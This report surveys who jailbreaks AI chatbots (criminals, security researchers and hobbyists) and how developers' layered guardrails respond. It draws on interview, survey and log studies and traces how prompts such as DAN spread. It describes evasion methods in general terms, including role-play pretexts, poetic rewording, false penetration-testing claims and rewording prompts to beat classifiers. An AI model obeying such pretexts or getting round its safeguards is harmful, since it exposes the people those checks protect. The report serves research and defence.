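# Who uses jailbreaks: criminals, security researchers and hobbyists, and how each group shapes AI guardrails

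## What jailbreaks and guardrails are, and who the three groups are

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which answer requests written in ordinary language. For example, a company might train a homework chatbot for children never to swear. When a child asks for a swearword, the chatbot declines. If the child then gets the word by asking for a line of dialogue for an angry pirate, that second request is a jailbreak. Other people use jailbreaks to try to get malware or instructions for a weapon.

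People first used the word "jailbreak" for phones. Inie, Stray and Derczynski recall in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) that early iPhone owners jailbroke their devices to change the background image or install pirated software. That took specialist knowledge, whereas people can attack a chatbot using plain language. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people were posting chatbot failures on Twitter and Reddit within hours of each big company's launch.

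Guardrails are all the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters around the model, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a direct attack by the user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In the typical prompt injection, the user is instead the victim of someone who has planted text in a web page or an email. When the user asks the model to summarise the page or email, the model treats the planted text as an instruction and, for example, sends the user's private data to a stranger. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection.

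The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" still overlap. An earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* filed jailbreaking under prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison called a misclassification in January 2024. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, separates the two most neatly. It defines a jailbreak by its goal of defeating the model's own safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, in which untrusted text overrides instructions that the model should have trusted. By that test, many entries in HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest, were injections. Contestants mostly had to make a model print "I have been PWNED" despite the organisers' filters and instructions, and no safety training forbids that phrase. Inie and colleagues nonetheless describe the entries as a dataset of jailbreaks.

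OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra has separate entries for jailbreaks and indirect injections. The difference matters for who uses jailbreaks, because an indirect injection needs a victim, while anyone with a chat window can try a jailbreak alone, just to see whether it works.

### The layers, in the order a request meets them

Developers stack several guardrails so that one can fail without the whole system failing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this defence in depth. Lists of the layers vary. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) has six stages, including changes to the prompt and interventions inside the model as it runs. For a request to a commercial chatbot, five layers matter most.

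**Account checks.** Some checks apply to the account, before the user sends a request. Anthropic tries to block fraudulent sign-ups, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). What a company knows about an account can also decide which model answers. OpenAI gives accounts it judges to be higher risk a stricter version of Astra, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.2 for everybody, and Claude Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards, for organisations that pass its verification programmes, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because this layer has information only about the customer, it can't distinguish a criminal using a stolen account with a clean history from anybody else.

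**The input classifier.** A classifier is a separate model that scans text and blocks what it flags as harmful. The input classifier scans the prompt, with little or no information about who wrote it. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. A dual-use request is one that a defender and an attacker could both make in the same words. Because the wording reveals so little about intent, Anthropic blocks broadly, and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. At the launch of Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would still block some harmless requests.

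Classifiers also cover only the harms their makers train them on. The ones Anthropic first deployed in May 2025 covered only biological weapons, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Classifiers also cover only the traffic the company runs them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in coverage, which Anthropic itself disclosed.

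**The model's own refusal** comes from training, in which developers show a model thousands of requests it should decline so that it learns to recognise others like them. The method is only partly effective, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, which describes how researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into poetic language. The model sees more than an input classifier that scans a single prompt, because it has the whole conversation and any instructions from the company whose app it runs in. But it can't check whether a user's story is true. Researchers at the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if they told it that they were testing the network's defences. They reported this to Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later because closing it could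 also have stopped companies from testing their own networks. Anthropic has since moved that decision to other layers. Fable's classifiers now block penetration testing, as such simulated attacks are called, and an older model answers instead, while verified organisations can apply for Mythos.

**The output classifier** scans the answer as the model produces it. It can catch a plainly dangerous reply to a heavily disguised question. It has trouble with replies in code words, which can look innocent unless they are read alongside the question. For that reason, Anthropic later replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that scans both sides of the exchange together.

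**Later review and bans.** The guardrails described so far have to check every message immediately, using little computing power. Monitoring after the fact doesn't have these limits and is more accurate, but the user has already received the answer. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then looks across an account for misuse that shows only in the aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. According to The Indian Express, the company also discovered through monitoring for suspicious activity that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. SC Media reports that OpenAI combines automated and human review and considers severity and repetition before it acts on an account.

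Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers every kind of breach of its terms, and outsiders can't tell how many involved a jailbreak. Review is also limited by how long the company keeps the data, the enormous volume to check, and companies' wariness of banning legitimate customers.

All five layers are designed for a model that runs on the developer's computers. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run privately and alter. On a private machine there is no account to ban, no log for the developer to review, and no classifier unless the user installs one. Only the trained refusal remains, and NIST's list of known attacks includes further training that removes it. The result is an uncensored model, one that no longer refuses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the Times that this was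 very complicated a year earlier and that "now you can just do it from your phone". Anyone who wants an unrestricted model can therefore either jailbreak a guarded one or download an altered one, and their choice gives some indication of how much they need the guarded model's abilities.

### How people measure a jailbreak

The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when someone uses a given jailbreak. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tested prompts that people had shared online and found five that reached 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models at the time. Recent rates are much lower. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, a success rate of 8.5%, compared with 41% for its predecessor. SC Media reports a rate of 5.4% for Fable 5 in Anthropic's automated tests, compared with 56.6% for the earlier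 Claude Opus 4.8.

The two companies' numbers aren't directly comparable because each company chose its own requests and its own attacker. Anthropic's attacker had 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever a guardrail blocked it. Anthropic's tasks were mostly simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server, and the company said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on complex, realistic tasks.

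A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the guardrails on most or all questions in a forbidden field. Testers differ on how broad it must be. In an earlier test of its classifiers, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten questions on a list in detail. For Fable 5, Anthropic described it more loosely, as a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". In July 2026 Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were still working on a common definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

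Breadth gets this much attention because serious harm usually takes many steps. Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that a model would contribute to a weapon mostly through repeated exchanges over a long period. A single leaked fact that anyone could look up adds almost nothing. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, and it expects people to find universal ones eventually. It therefore aims to keep them rare, hard to develop and quick to patch.

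Much of the argument about whether that is good enough concerns uplift and friction. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available to them. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Friction is the time, skill and money that guardrails add to misuse without making it impossible. The scale measures it by how hard a technique is to obtain and how much work it takes to turn into an attack. Some jailbreaks get past the guardrails but degrade the model's abilities so badly that they provide little uplift. Friction also affects honest users, and OpenAI admitted that Astra would launch with more of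 it than the company ultimately wanted.

### The three groups

| Group | Aim | Resources | What they do with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money, or access to other people's systems and data | From one person with a chatbot subscription to organised teams | Use it on victims, or sell it |
| Security researchers | Finding weaknesses so that somebody fixes them; pay and publication | Working hours, automated tools, sometimes a developer's cooperation | Report it to the developer, or publish it |
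| Hobbyists | Curiosity, fun, protest, or a model without restrictions | Spare time and other people's prompts | Share it, or keep it quiet so that it goes on working |

This report groups state-backed hackers with the criminals. Their aim is often espionage, but they too use jailbreaks against people who have not agreed to it, and company investigators tend to find them by the same methods. The biggest difference is money, because a government team has the funds to keep working through obstacles that would put off a petty thief.

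The groups are roles, and one person can hold several. The 28 people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed included a penetration tester, professors, an artist, a distinguished engineer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm, and their employers included Microsoft and Google. A penetration tester could jailbreak chatbots at night for amusement, post one result and send another to a company that pays for it. Successful jailbreaks also spread between the groups. Hobbyists' public collections became a resource for developers, who urgently needed people to find the gaps, and a fraudster can copy a prompt that somebody posted as a joke.

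The wording of a request also doesn't reveal the user's role. Hired testers and criminals both routinely break into servers, raise their privileges and move on to the next machine, so they may ask for the same help. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authority. Of the five layers, only the account checks and the later review have much evidence about that.

### What each kind of evidence reaches

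In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues began interviewing the people who posted most about jailbreaking, and asked each for further names. They concluded that the activity was non-malicious, as one might expect, since criminals had good reason to avoid being interviewed.

Public forums and prompt-sharing sites show only the people who post. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had shared jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Discord and similar places over a year. The number of people behind those accounts may differ, and the count misses anyone who keeps a method private or copies prompts without sharing any. Criminal forums show what sellers advertise, which may not be what they can deliver.

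Logs and company incident reports cover only careless or unlucky attackers, who left their records exposed or whose pattern of use stood out. They leave out careful attackers and everyone who runs an uncensored model at home.

Contests, bounties and commissioned tests reach people a company invites or pays. Anthropic's ten-question test drew 183 active participants, who together spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Such tests measure how long guardrails hold against skilled people who follow the rules and work on questions the developer chose. A criminal with a profitable method has little reason to enter, though Anthropic hopes bounty money will bring in some jailbreaks that people would otherwise sell or keep secret.

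## Interviews with people who jailbreak for fun or study

Inie and colleagues began interviewing in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, when the people attacking it had no agreed name for what they did. Six participants called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and only two called it jailbreaking. Others suggested scrying, alchemy or spellcasting. The researchers settled on red teaming, a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses in one's own side. Security companies use the term for attacking a system so that someone can fix it.

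The researchers stopped at 28 people because new interviews no longer changed their categories. They recorded 1,603 minutes, a little under an hour per person. They told participants the aims of the study only at the end. They also invited participants to share their screens and attack a model live, since people often can't describe a skill they can demonstrate. Besides the jobs already mentioned, the group included a game designer, a startup founder, a policy research manager, several students and someone out of work. It was overwhelmingly male. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to talk.

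The researchers then marked more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and grouped them into themes. This method, called grounded theory, builds a description from interviews rather than testing a hypothesis, so they mostly chose not to count how many people held each view. Their work can show that a motive exists but is a poor guide to how common that motive is.

### Five traits and a handful of motives

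Inie's team defined the activity by five traits. It is limit-seeking, because participants wanted to find the point at which a model would do something its creators had tried to prevent. It is non-malicious, and it is manual, meaning that people write the prompts by hand. It is a team effort even among strangers, who borrowed each other's prompts and took care to credit them. It also requires what the researchers called an alchemist mindset, a readiness to mix things together without knowing why they work. One participant compared it to "hacking at something with a machete". The researchers also catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques, many of which had stopped working by the time the final version of the paper appeared, partly because the attackers had discussed them where developers could read them.

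Most participants jailbroke models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described falling into a kind of trance of trial and error and spending an hour or two on something he had never planned to try. Another couldn't get a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Marvel's Drax, asked instead for a story in which the two discussed their feelings, and liked that better. Some made a game of getting output they knew was forbidden, and one challenged friends and family to play. Alex Albert, who ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors posted and voted on prompts, told Fortune (2023) that a successful prompt felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. His newsletter had gained several thousand followers in about two months.

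Other participants were motivated by worry. One did not want Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or anyone else to believe that the company had powerful AI under control, and thought public failures were the way to make the point. Another said developers had to know about prompt injection because some products should not exist until there was a fix. Jailbreaking also offered work and attention. A few participants already worked on professional red teams, one admitted that he just wanted to be hired, and one had reached 100,000 people with a post in which ChatGPT rewrote the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of Chaucer.

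Participants judged their own activity mainly by who might get hurt. Several doubted that the offensive outputs that got the most press coverage were the most harmful. One argued that when a private chatbot is rude to someone who spent twenty messages goading it, nobody else is affected, but objected to people tricking social media bots into insulting third parties. The harms participants mentioned most often were misinformation, automated hacking, and attacks on any product that takes instructions in ordinary language.

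The professionals were looking for failures to record, while hobbyists often just wanted the model to obey and stopped when the answer was good enough. Most non-professionals spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They kept their results in scattered notes and thought they should be tidier. This limits how much developers can learn from hobbyists, because a screenshot of a funny answer rarely shows how many attempts came before it.

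### How far "non-malicious" can be trusted

Inie's team acknowledged that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes, but said they were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks and that a practice people kept hidden would not count as red teaming. This makes the finding partly circular. A fraudster who copies a prompt and uses it privately falls outside that definition and would not have been among the most active public posters either, so the interviews were very unlikely to include a malicious participant. They are good evidence that a community of harmless enthusiasts existed at the start of 2023, but they don't show what share of all jailbreakers those enthusiasts made up.

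Jailbreaking without harmful intent can still lead to harm. One participant noticed that visitors could hijack the instructions of a website that used AI to write and illustrate children's stories. He didn't attack the site himself, but he explained the method to someone who did, and the site began producing pictures of people being beheaded.

To learn how common each motive is, researchers have to start with people who have not already identified themselves as jailbreakers. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Just over a third used a chatbot at least weekly, and the researchers collected 906 usable questionnaires from this group. Because many people wouldn't recognise the word "jailbreak", they asked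 whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and whether the person had then tried to get the answer anyway.

About a quarter of the sample, 231 people, had tried jailbreaking, and roughly half of those had done so more than once. Similar numbers said they were exploring the chatbot's limits (129), wanted entertainment (121) or were after specific information (120), and people could give more than one reason. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of the jailbreakers, a smaller gap than in the 28 interviews. If the figures hold for the whole country, about one British adult in eleven had tried jailbreaking by mid-2024, a far larger group than the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing prompts online.

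This group is also much looser. The questionnaire counted attempts whether or not they worked, so someone who rephrased a question once counts alongside someone who spent an afternoon on it. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this better than "jailbreaking."

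Most people who push past a refusal therefore resemble Inie's participants, without the skill or the audience. The exception is the group who wanted specific information. People leave things out even in anonymous surveys, and nobody asked this group what the information was, so their answers don't distinguish a would-be poisoner from a novelist checking a plot point.

### What beginners can do

Inie's team mostly spoke to experienced people, which leaves open whether the ordinary user in Grosse and Ebert's survey has much chance of success. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested this with 92 volunteers who had all used ChatGPT before. The volunteers rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers classed the half who scored 5 or below as novices and the rest as experts. In each group, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts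 and 23 had to work alone.

Each participant tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers took the idea from the arrest of a man in China who had allegedly used ChatGPT to do this. They explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and leave when they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card. Human annotators graded the answers, and the researchers compared each person's best result and their total across all attempts.

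Experts reached the highest grades more often than novices and more often succeeded in several different ways, while some novices never got past a refusal. Much of the difference lay in their first attempts. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and all of those requests failed. Many novices then made small changes to the wording, which also failed.

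The novices who went further did surprisingly well. The experts tended to imitate famous prompts, down to the same keywords, whereas novices came up with a wider range of pretexts, perhaps because they had seen fewer examples. One of these types of pretext was new to the researchers, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer. Developers' filters that recognise well-known prompts will catch people who copy them, but will do less to stop beginners who make up their own stories.

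Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to people's best results (p = 0.116), though with 46 people in each group the study could have missed a modest effect. Automation was more useful after the volunteers had finished. The researchers built a simple system in which one model rewrote prompts and another graded the answers, and it turned 729 of 766 failed attempts by the volunteers into successes, so the manual work that Inie's team had observed was already becoming optional.

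Participants in the experiment graded their own expertise, and very few rated themselves 8 or higher. The experiment used only one forbidden request, on a model that is now several generations old. The results show that a beginner could get through weak guardrails in early 2024, but not how a beginner would fare against the classifiers that companies have since added to guard the most dangerous subjects.

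A more recent experiment suggests that the subject makes a big difference. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people from South Korea's regional universities, whose graduates are often stereotyped as inferior to those from Seoul. After 20 minutes of training, participants had 45 minutes to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to produce that stereotype. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Most struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success, often by turning their own experiences of discrimination into scenarios.

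Sixty-three per cent is a high success rate for near-beginners on commercial products, but the participants scored their own attempts, and a sneering remark at a fictional job interview is much harder to define for a classifier than instructions for a weapon. The more useful lesson for developers is that people who had lived with such insults could find versions that an outside tester might miss.

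### From pastime to paid work

One of Inie's participants guessed that the active scene was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter". In April 2026 the journalist Jamie Bartlett reported in The Guardian on David McCarthy, who runs a Discord server for jailbreakers with almost 9,000 members. Many people join a server and never post, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the scene has clearly grown. McCarthy also teaches security staff, so hobbyists and professionals can learn from the same person.

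Bartlett also profiled Valen Tagliabue, who started as a hobbyist and now tests models for pay. According to Podcast Insider's summary of a Guardian podcast on the same reporting, Tagliabue uses psychological manipulation, without code, to get chatbots to say what their makers trained them to avoid. Inie's participants did something similar without pay.

Professional red teamers learned from amateurs from the start. One member of a company red team told Inie's researchers that the team's academic methods had suited earlier AI systems but not chatbots. The team started over, doing what people on Twitter had been doing for six months and building new tools as it went.

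For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts for testing models. Fifteen were doctoral students, and one was in high school. One participant became interested after seeing Reddit users post ChatGPT conversations that included detailed answers about robbery. Another saw people in an online community discussing how to "tame" a social chatbot and collected their posts as research data. A third entered a red-teaming competition in 2024 and expanded the work into larger projects. Others started through European regulation or because they wanted to repair models after attacking them.

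This newer group differs from the hobbyists in ways that affect guardrails. Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search problem, aiming to cover as many possible prompts as efficiently as possible, often with automated tools. One said he didn't much like work that was "all about rewriting prompts", because it contributed little technically. Nineteen tested models with single messages only, whereas hobbyists mostly converse, and Kim's volunteers averaged nearly seven exchanges per attack. A developer who trains a model against collections of single prompts is therefore preparing it for different attacks from those a patient person would make in conversation.

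Inie's team had trouble reaching criminals, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had similar trouble reaching people in industry. They invited 16 people from companies, but only three accepted, partly because company red teams usually work under confidentiality. Paid testers inside the big laboratories probably have the most direct influence on guardrails, but interviewers know comparatively little about them.

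Hobbyists no longer need a job to make money from jailbreaking. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies.

### What the work does to people

Tagliabue told Bartlett that the work was emotionally hard. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have also done it, wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that pushing AI systems to extremes "takes a deep emotional toll" and that they expected to remember one image of a dead face for a long time.

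Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that the strain on red-teamers is a workplace safety problem and differs in kind from the strain on content moderators. Moderators look at terrible things that other people made, while red-teamers have to think them up, play the person who wants them, persuade the model to produce them, write up the result and start again. To check whether a model will write racist propaganda, for instance, a tester may have to adopt the outlook and coded vocabulary of a white supremacist. Pendse's team connect this work to moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, or fail to stop, something that violates their own values.

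Pendse's team argue that people can get hurt even when the other party is a chatbot. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when she communicated only by text.

There is less direct evidence about red-teamers than about these comparison groups. *AURA* (2024), an interview study of people who handle harmful content for AI companies, traced moral injury to adversarial testing as well as to the content itself. But *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that little research existed on the psychological effects. Participants in an early Anthropic red-teaming study felt positively about the task, a result that Pendse's team acknowledge but argue doesn't represent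 everyone.

Kim's experiment also measured participants before and after. Distress rose sharply over the 45 minutes (Cohen's d of 1.08, where 0.8 counts as large), and so did negative feelings. Participants also came to believe that others valued their group less. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might turn out badly, even though the researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.

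Yet 14 of the 20 said the session was too short, participants' individual self-esteem didn't measurably change, and many felt empowered by helping to protect people like themselves. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking a model from the effect of reading insults about oneself for most of an hour. It also deliberately matched people to the prejudice that hurt them, which a typical hobbyist would have no reason to do.

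Hobbyists have some protection that employees lack, because they choose their own targets and can stop when they've had enough. Even so, one of Inie's participants was testing a counselling chatbot when it told him to kill himself after he described ordinary problems. Paid testers can't always walk away. According to Pendse's team, they may also have signed agreements that bar them from discussing what they saw, or work as contractors without health benefits. The team wants employers to borrow protective habits from actors, therapists and conflict photographers, who also deal with distressing material at work. Developers have a practical reason to listen, since much of their knowledge of how models fail comes from these testers.

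### Censorship, and who else reads the prompts

Some people jailbreak because they object to the guardrails themselves. Bartlett's podcast describes people who see the companies' decisions as "a kind of information jail" and regard it as their job to get the model out. On this view, a private company has decided what adults may ask without giving them a say. In an interview summarised in Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator argues that heavy guardrails damage a model's abilities and creativity.

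These complaints have some merit. The person writing a gory scene in Grosse and Ebert's survey had done nothing wrong, and developers admit that their models refuse some harmless requests. One of Inie's participants pointed out that almost any real help can harm something, even if only the cockroaches in his house. Another complained that patched models gave answers so bland that they seemed to have an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition". Distrust of companies can also be public-spirited, as with the participant who jailbroke chatbots to undermine Altman's confidence.

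The objection to censorship is weaker when applied to every guardrail. It applies most strongly to refusals such as declining to describe a battle, which affect the public very differently from refusals to help with ransomware.

One objection to sharing jailbreaks in public is that criminals can copy them. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks online threats, said a niche interest had become an ecosystem across several platforms, from public forums where newcomers find jailbreaks to Telegram channels where people sell them. He said that merely breaking a chatbot's rules can be legal, and that the thin line between that and crime makes the dangerous users hard to track.

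People who share jailbreaks are not often criticised for it. Only one of Inie's participants reported any negative feedback, from somebody who feared that the participant's article would make jailbreaking a new craze. They mainly argue that secrecy protects the companies more than the public. In their view, users ought to know how easily these systems fail, and developers fix flaws that become embarrassing. Pliny went further after taking part in an Anthropic jailbreak challenge, calling on the company to release the data so that others could work on defences.

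Experience partly supports them. Inie's participants watched methods stop working from one week to the next, and the researchers attributed this partly to the community's openness. But the benefit depends on a developer who reads the posts and can change the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't patch their copies, so a published method keeps working on them. Even with a hosted chatbot, everyone who reads the post can use the method until the developer fixes the flaw.

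## Jailbreak prompts shared in public

People post jailbreaks publicly, so researchers can count the posts, trace them from site to site and test whether they work. Shen and colleagues did all of this for the first year after ChatGPT's release, and their results are now mainly useful as a history of 2023. They gathered 15,140 prompts from three sections of Reddit, six Discord servers (chat communities joined through an invitation link), three websites for trading prompts, and two existing datasets. Most were harmless, such as instructions that turn ChatGPT into a translator. The other 1,405, about 9%, were jailbreaks.

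The researchers mostly relied on posters to identify jailbreaks, counting a prompt as one if its author had labelled it that way or posted it in a jailbreak forum. Three people then sorted a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly with one another. The total is therefore a fairly reliable count of what people called jailbreaks, though many of the prompts may never have worked.

### A small core and a large fringe

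Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts (3.5%) kept posting and improving theirs for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. That works out to about 250 prompts, or 18% of the total, so most of the collection came from other accounts. The one-time posters could have supplied as much as 45%.

Jailbreak sharing was more concentrated in some communities than in others. On one Discord server, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks, while in Reddit's main ChatGPT section, 147 accounts shared 176. The most prolific user posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

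Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when the researchers collected their data, but they could extract prompts from only 183 of them. Nobody knows how many of the other members copied a prompt and used it.

To see whether the prompts were derived from one another, Shen's team grouped them by similarity of wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families were tiny. On average, each of these came from two accounts on two sites and disappeared within 42 days. The 11 largest families spread through 24 accounts on seven sites over 208 days. The researchers suggest that people passed on the prompts that worked and stopped sharing the rest.

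Their own tests support this only partly. On GPT-3.5, 27% of the prompts tested from the big families had a success rate above 95%. So did 12% of a random selection from the small families, and half of that 12% came from Discord. A developer who blocked only the big families would have missed some of the strongest prompts. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens (the word fragments that models read), 50% longer than an ordinary shared prompt, but longer jailbreaks were not reliably more successful.

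### How a prompt spread

Most families started on Reddit or Discord. The oldest and most widespread was "DAN", short for "do anything now", which asked ChatGPT to play a character without rules. Shen's team first found it on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. About a month later, variants appeared in other Reddit forums and on Discord. Prompt-sharing websites were usually the last to get new prompts, with an average lag of 23 days. DAN stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it.

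Some groups tried to slow this process. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments, the researchers found users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, so that developers wouldn't notice them. Several of Inie's participants, by contrast, argued for openness.

From September 2023, the main source of new jailbreaks shifted to websites, which supplied about three-quarters of them. Users had begun to offer prompts packaged with a model as ready-made chatbots, so visitors no longer had to copy a prompt. They used Reddit and Discord more for promotion.

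### One round of the arms race

Shen's team also measured the effect of a developer's countermeasures. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 big families with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, from fraud to financial advice. They asked each question five times and counted an attempt as a success only if the model answered.

The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of these questions without a jailbreak, including nearly every question about political lobbying, and an average of 69% with one. Jailbreaks made the most difference on topics where the model normally refused, such as illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5% to 52%.

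OpenAI's June version barely changed these results. The November version cut the average success rate from 69% to 10%, and 39 of the 55 prompts (71%) fell below 10%. Yet the model's answers to the same questions without a jailbreak hardly changed, so OpenAI had apparently not made it stricter about the subjects themselves. The researchers then attached some of the prompts that no longer worked to simple arithmetic questions, and the model refused those too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks.

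Shen's team then got past much of this safeguard by rewording the prompts. Changing a tenth of the words in the strongest prompt raised its success rate from 0.48 to 0.86. Across all the prompts, rewording raised the rate from 0.10 to at most 0.39, and beating the original score typically took fewer than ten tries. Three prompts from the small families had kept rates above 0.8 without any rewording. The update hindered people who casually copied prompts but delayed persistent users by perhaps only an afternoon.

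A jailbreak detector can start to miss more attacks within months if nobody updates it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) simulated chatbot traffic over 2023 by combining dated jailbreak prompts with harmless chats. Some of the data came from archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors voted on prompts, and they assumed that people used each prompt in proportion to its votes. They trained a classifier on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% within nine months.

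The classifier's performance decayed more slowly than talk of daily new attacks would suggest. When the researchers let it retrain itself every week on its own judgments, with no new human labels, it missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks while flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand. This retraining can work only if new prompts mostly resemble old ones. The test was fairly easy, however, because it covered hand-written, general-purpose prompts that fit in a single message and assumed that attackers knew nothing about the classifier. People who try to avoid detection, like the Discord group that kept its prompts quiet, would presumably be harder to catch.

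### What ordinary users ask for

Forum posts show what people share, but researchers need chat logs to see what people type into a chatbot. Companies rarely release these logs, so Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4, with no account required, to anyone who agreed to have their chats recorded. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, using the number of addresses as a rough count of people.

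Many users had pasted jailbreaks straight from the internet. The researchers tracked the seven most common and found 9,845 uses. Adding up each prompt's users gives at most 1,297 people, or about 0.6% of all users. DAN had the most users, 531, but people reused erotica prompts the most. The most used prompt in the logs was for erotica, and 211 people used it 3,903 times, an average of more than 18 each. Three prompts with openly erotic names made up about two-thirds of the 9,845 uses.

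These erotica prompts worked 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 16% for DAN. The gap is partly due to how success was scored. Zhao's team counted a success when automatic filters flagged the reply as offensive, so a polite, detailed answer to a dangerous question, such as how to commit a crime, would have counted as a failure even if the user got what they wanted.

The same problem affects the best-known figure from these logs, that sexual content made up 88.5% of the users' offensive messages. The figure comes from OpenAI's filter, which looks for categories such as sex, violence, hate and harassment and isn't designed to flag a calm request for malware. It shows that sexual content dominates among the messages the filter can detect, but not what proportion of requests involved fraud or hacking.

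Estimates of how common jailbreaking is depend heavily on the definition. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, pooled 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including Zhao's. They counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if the user's messages were toxic, and as a successful one if the model's replies were toxic too. By that rule, 73,941 attempts failed and 36,288 succeeded, together about 5% of all conversations.

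This figure measures crude language more than jailbreaks. It includes insults from users who wanted nothing forbidden and leaves out polite questions about explosives. Grosse and Ebert's figure, a quarter of weekly chatbot users, is much higher, as expected, because it covers a person's whole history with chatbots. Even so, it is far above the 0.6% who pasted a famous prompt, so most people who push past a refusal seem to do it in their own words.

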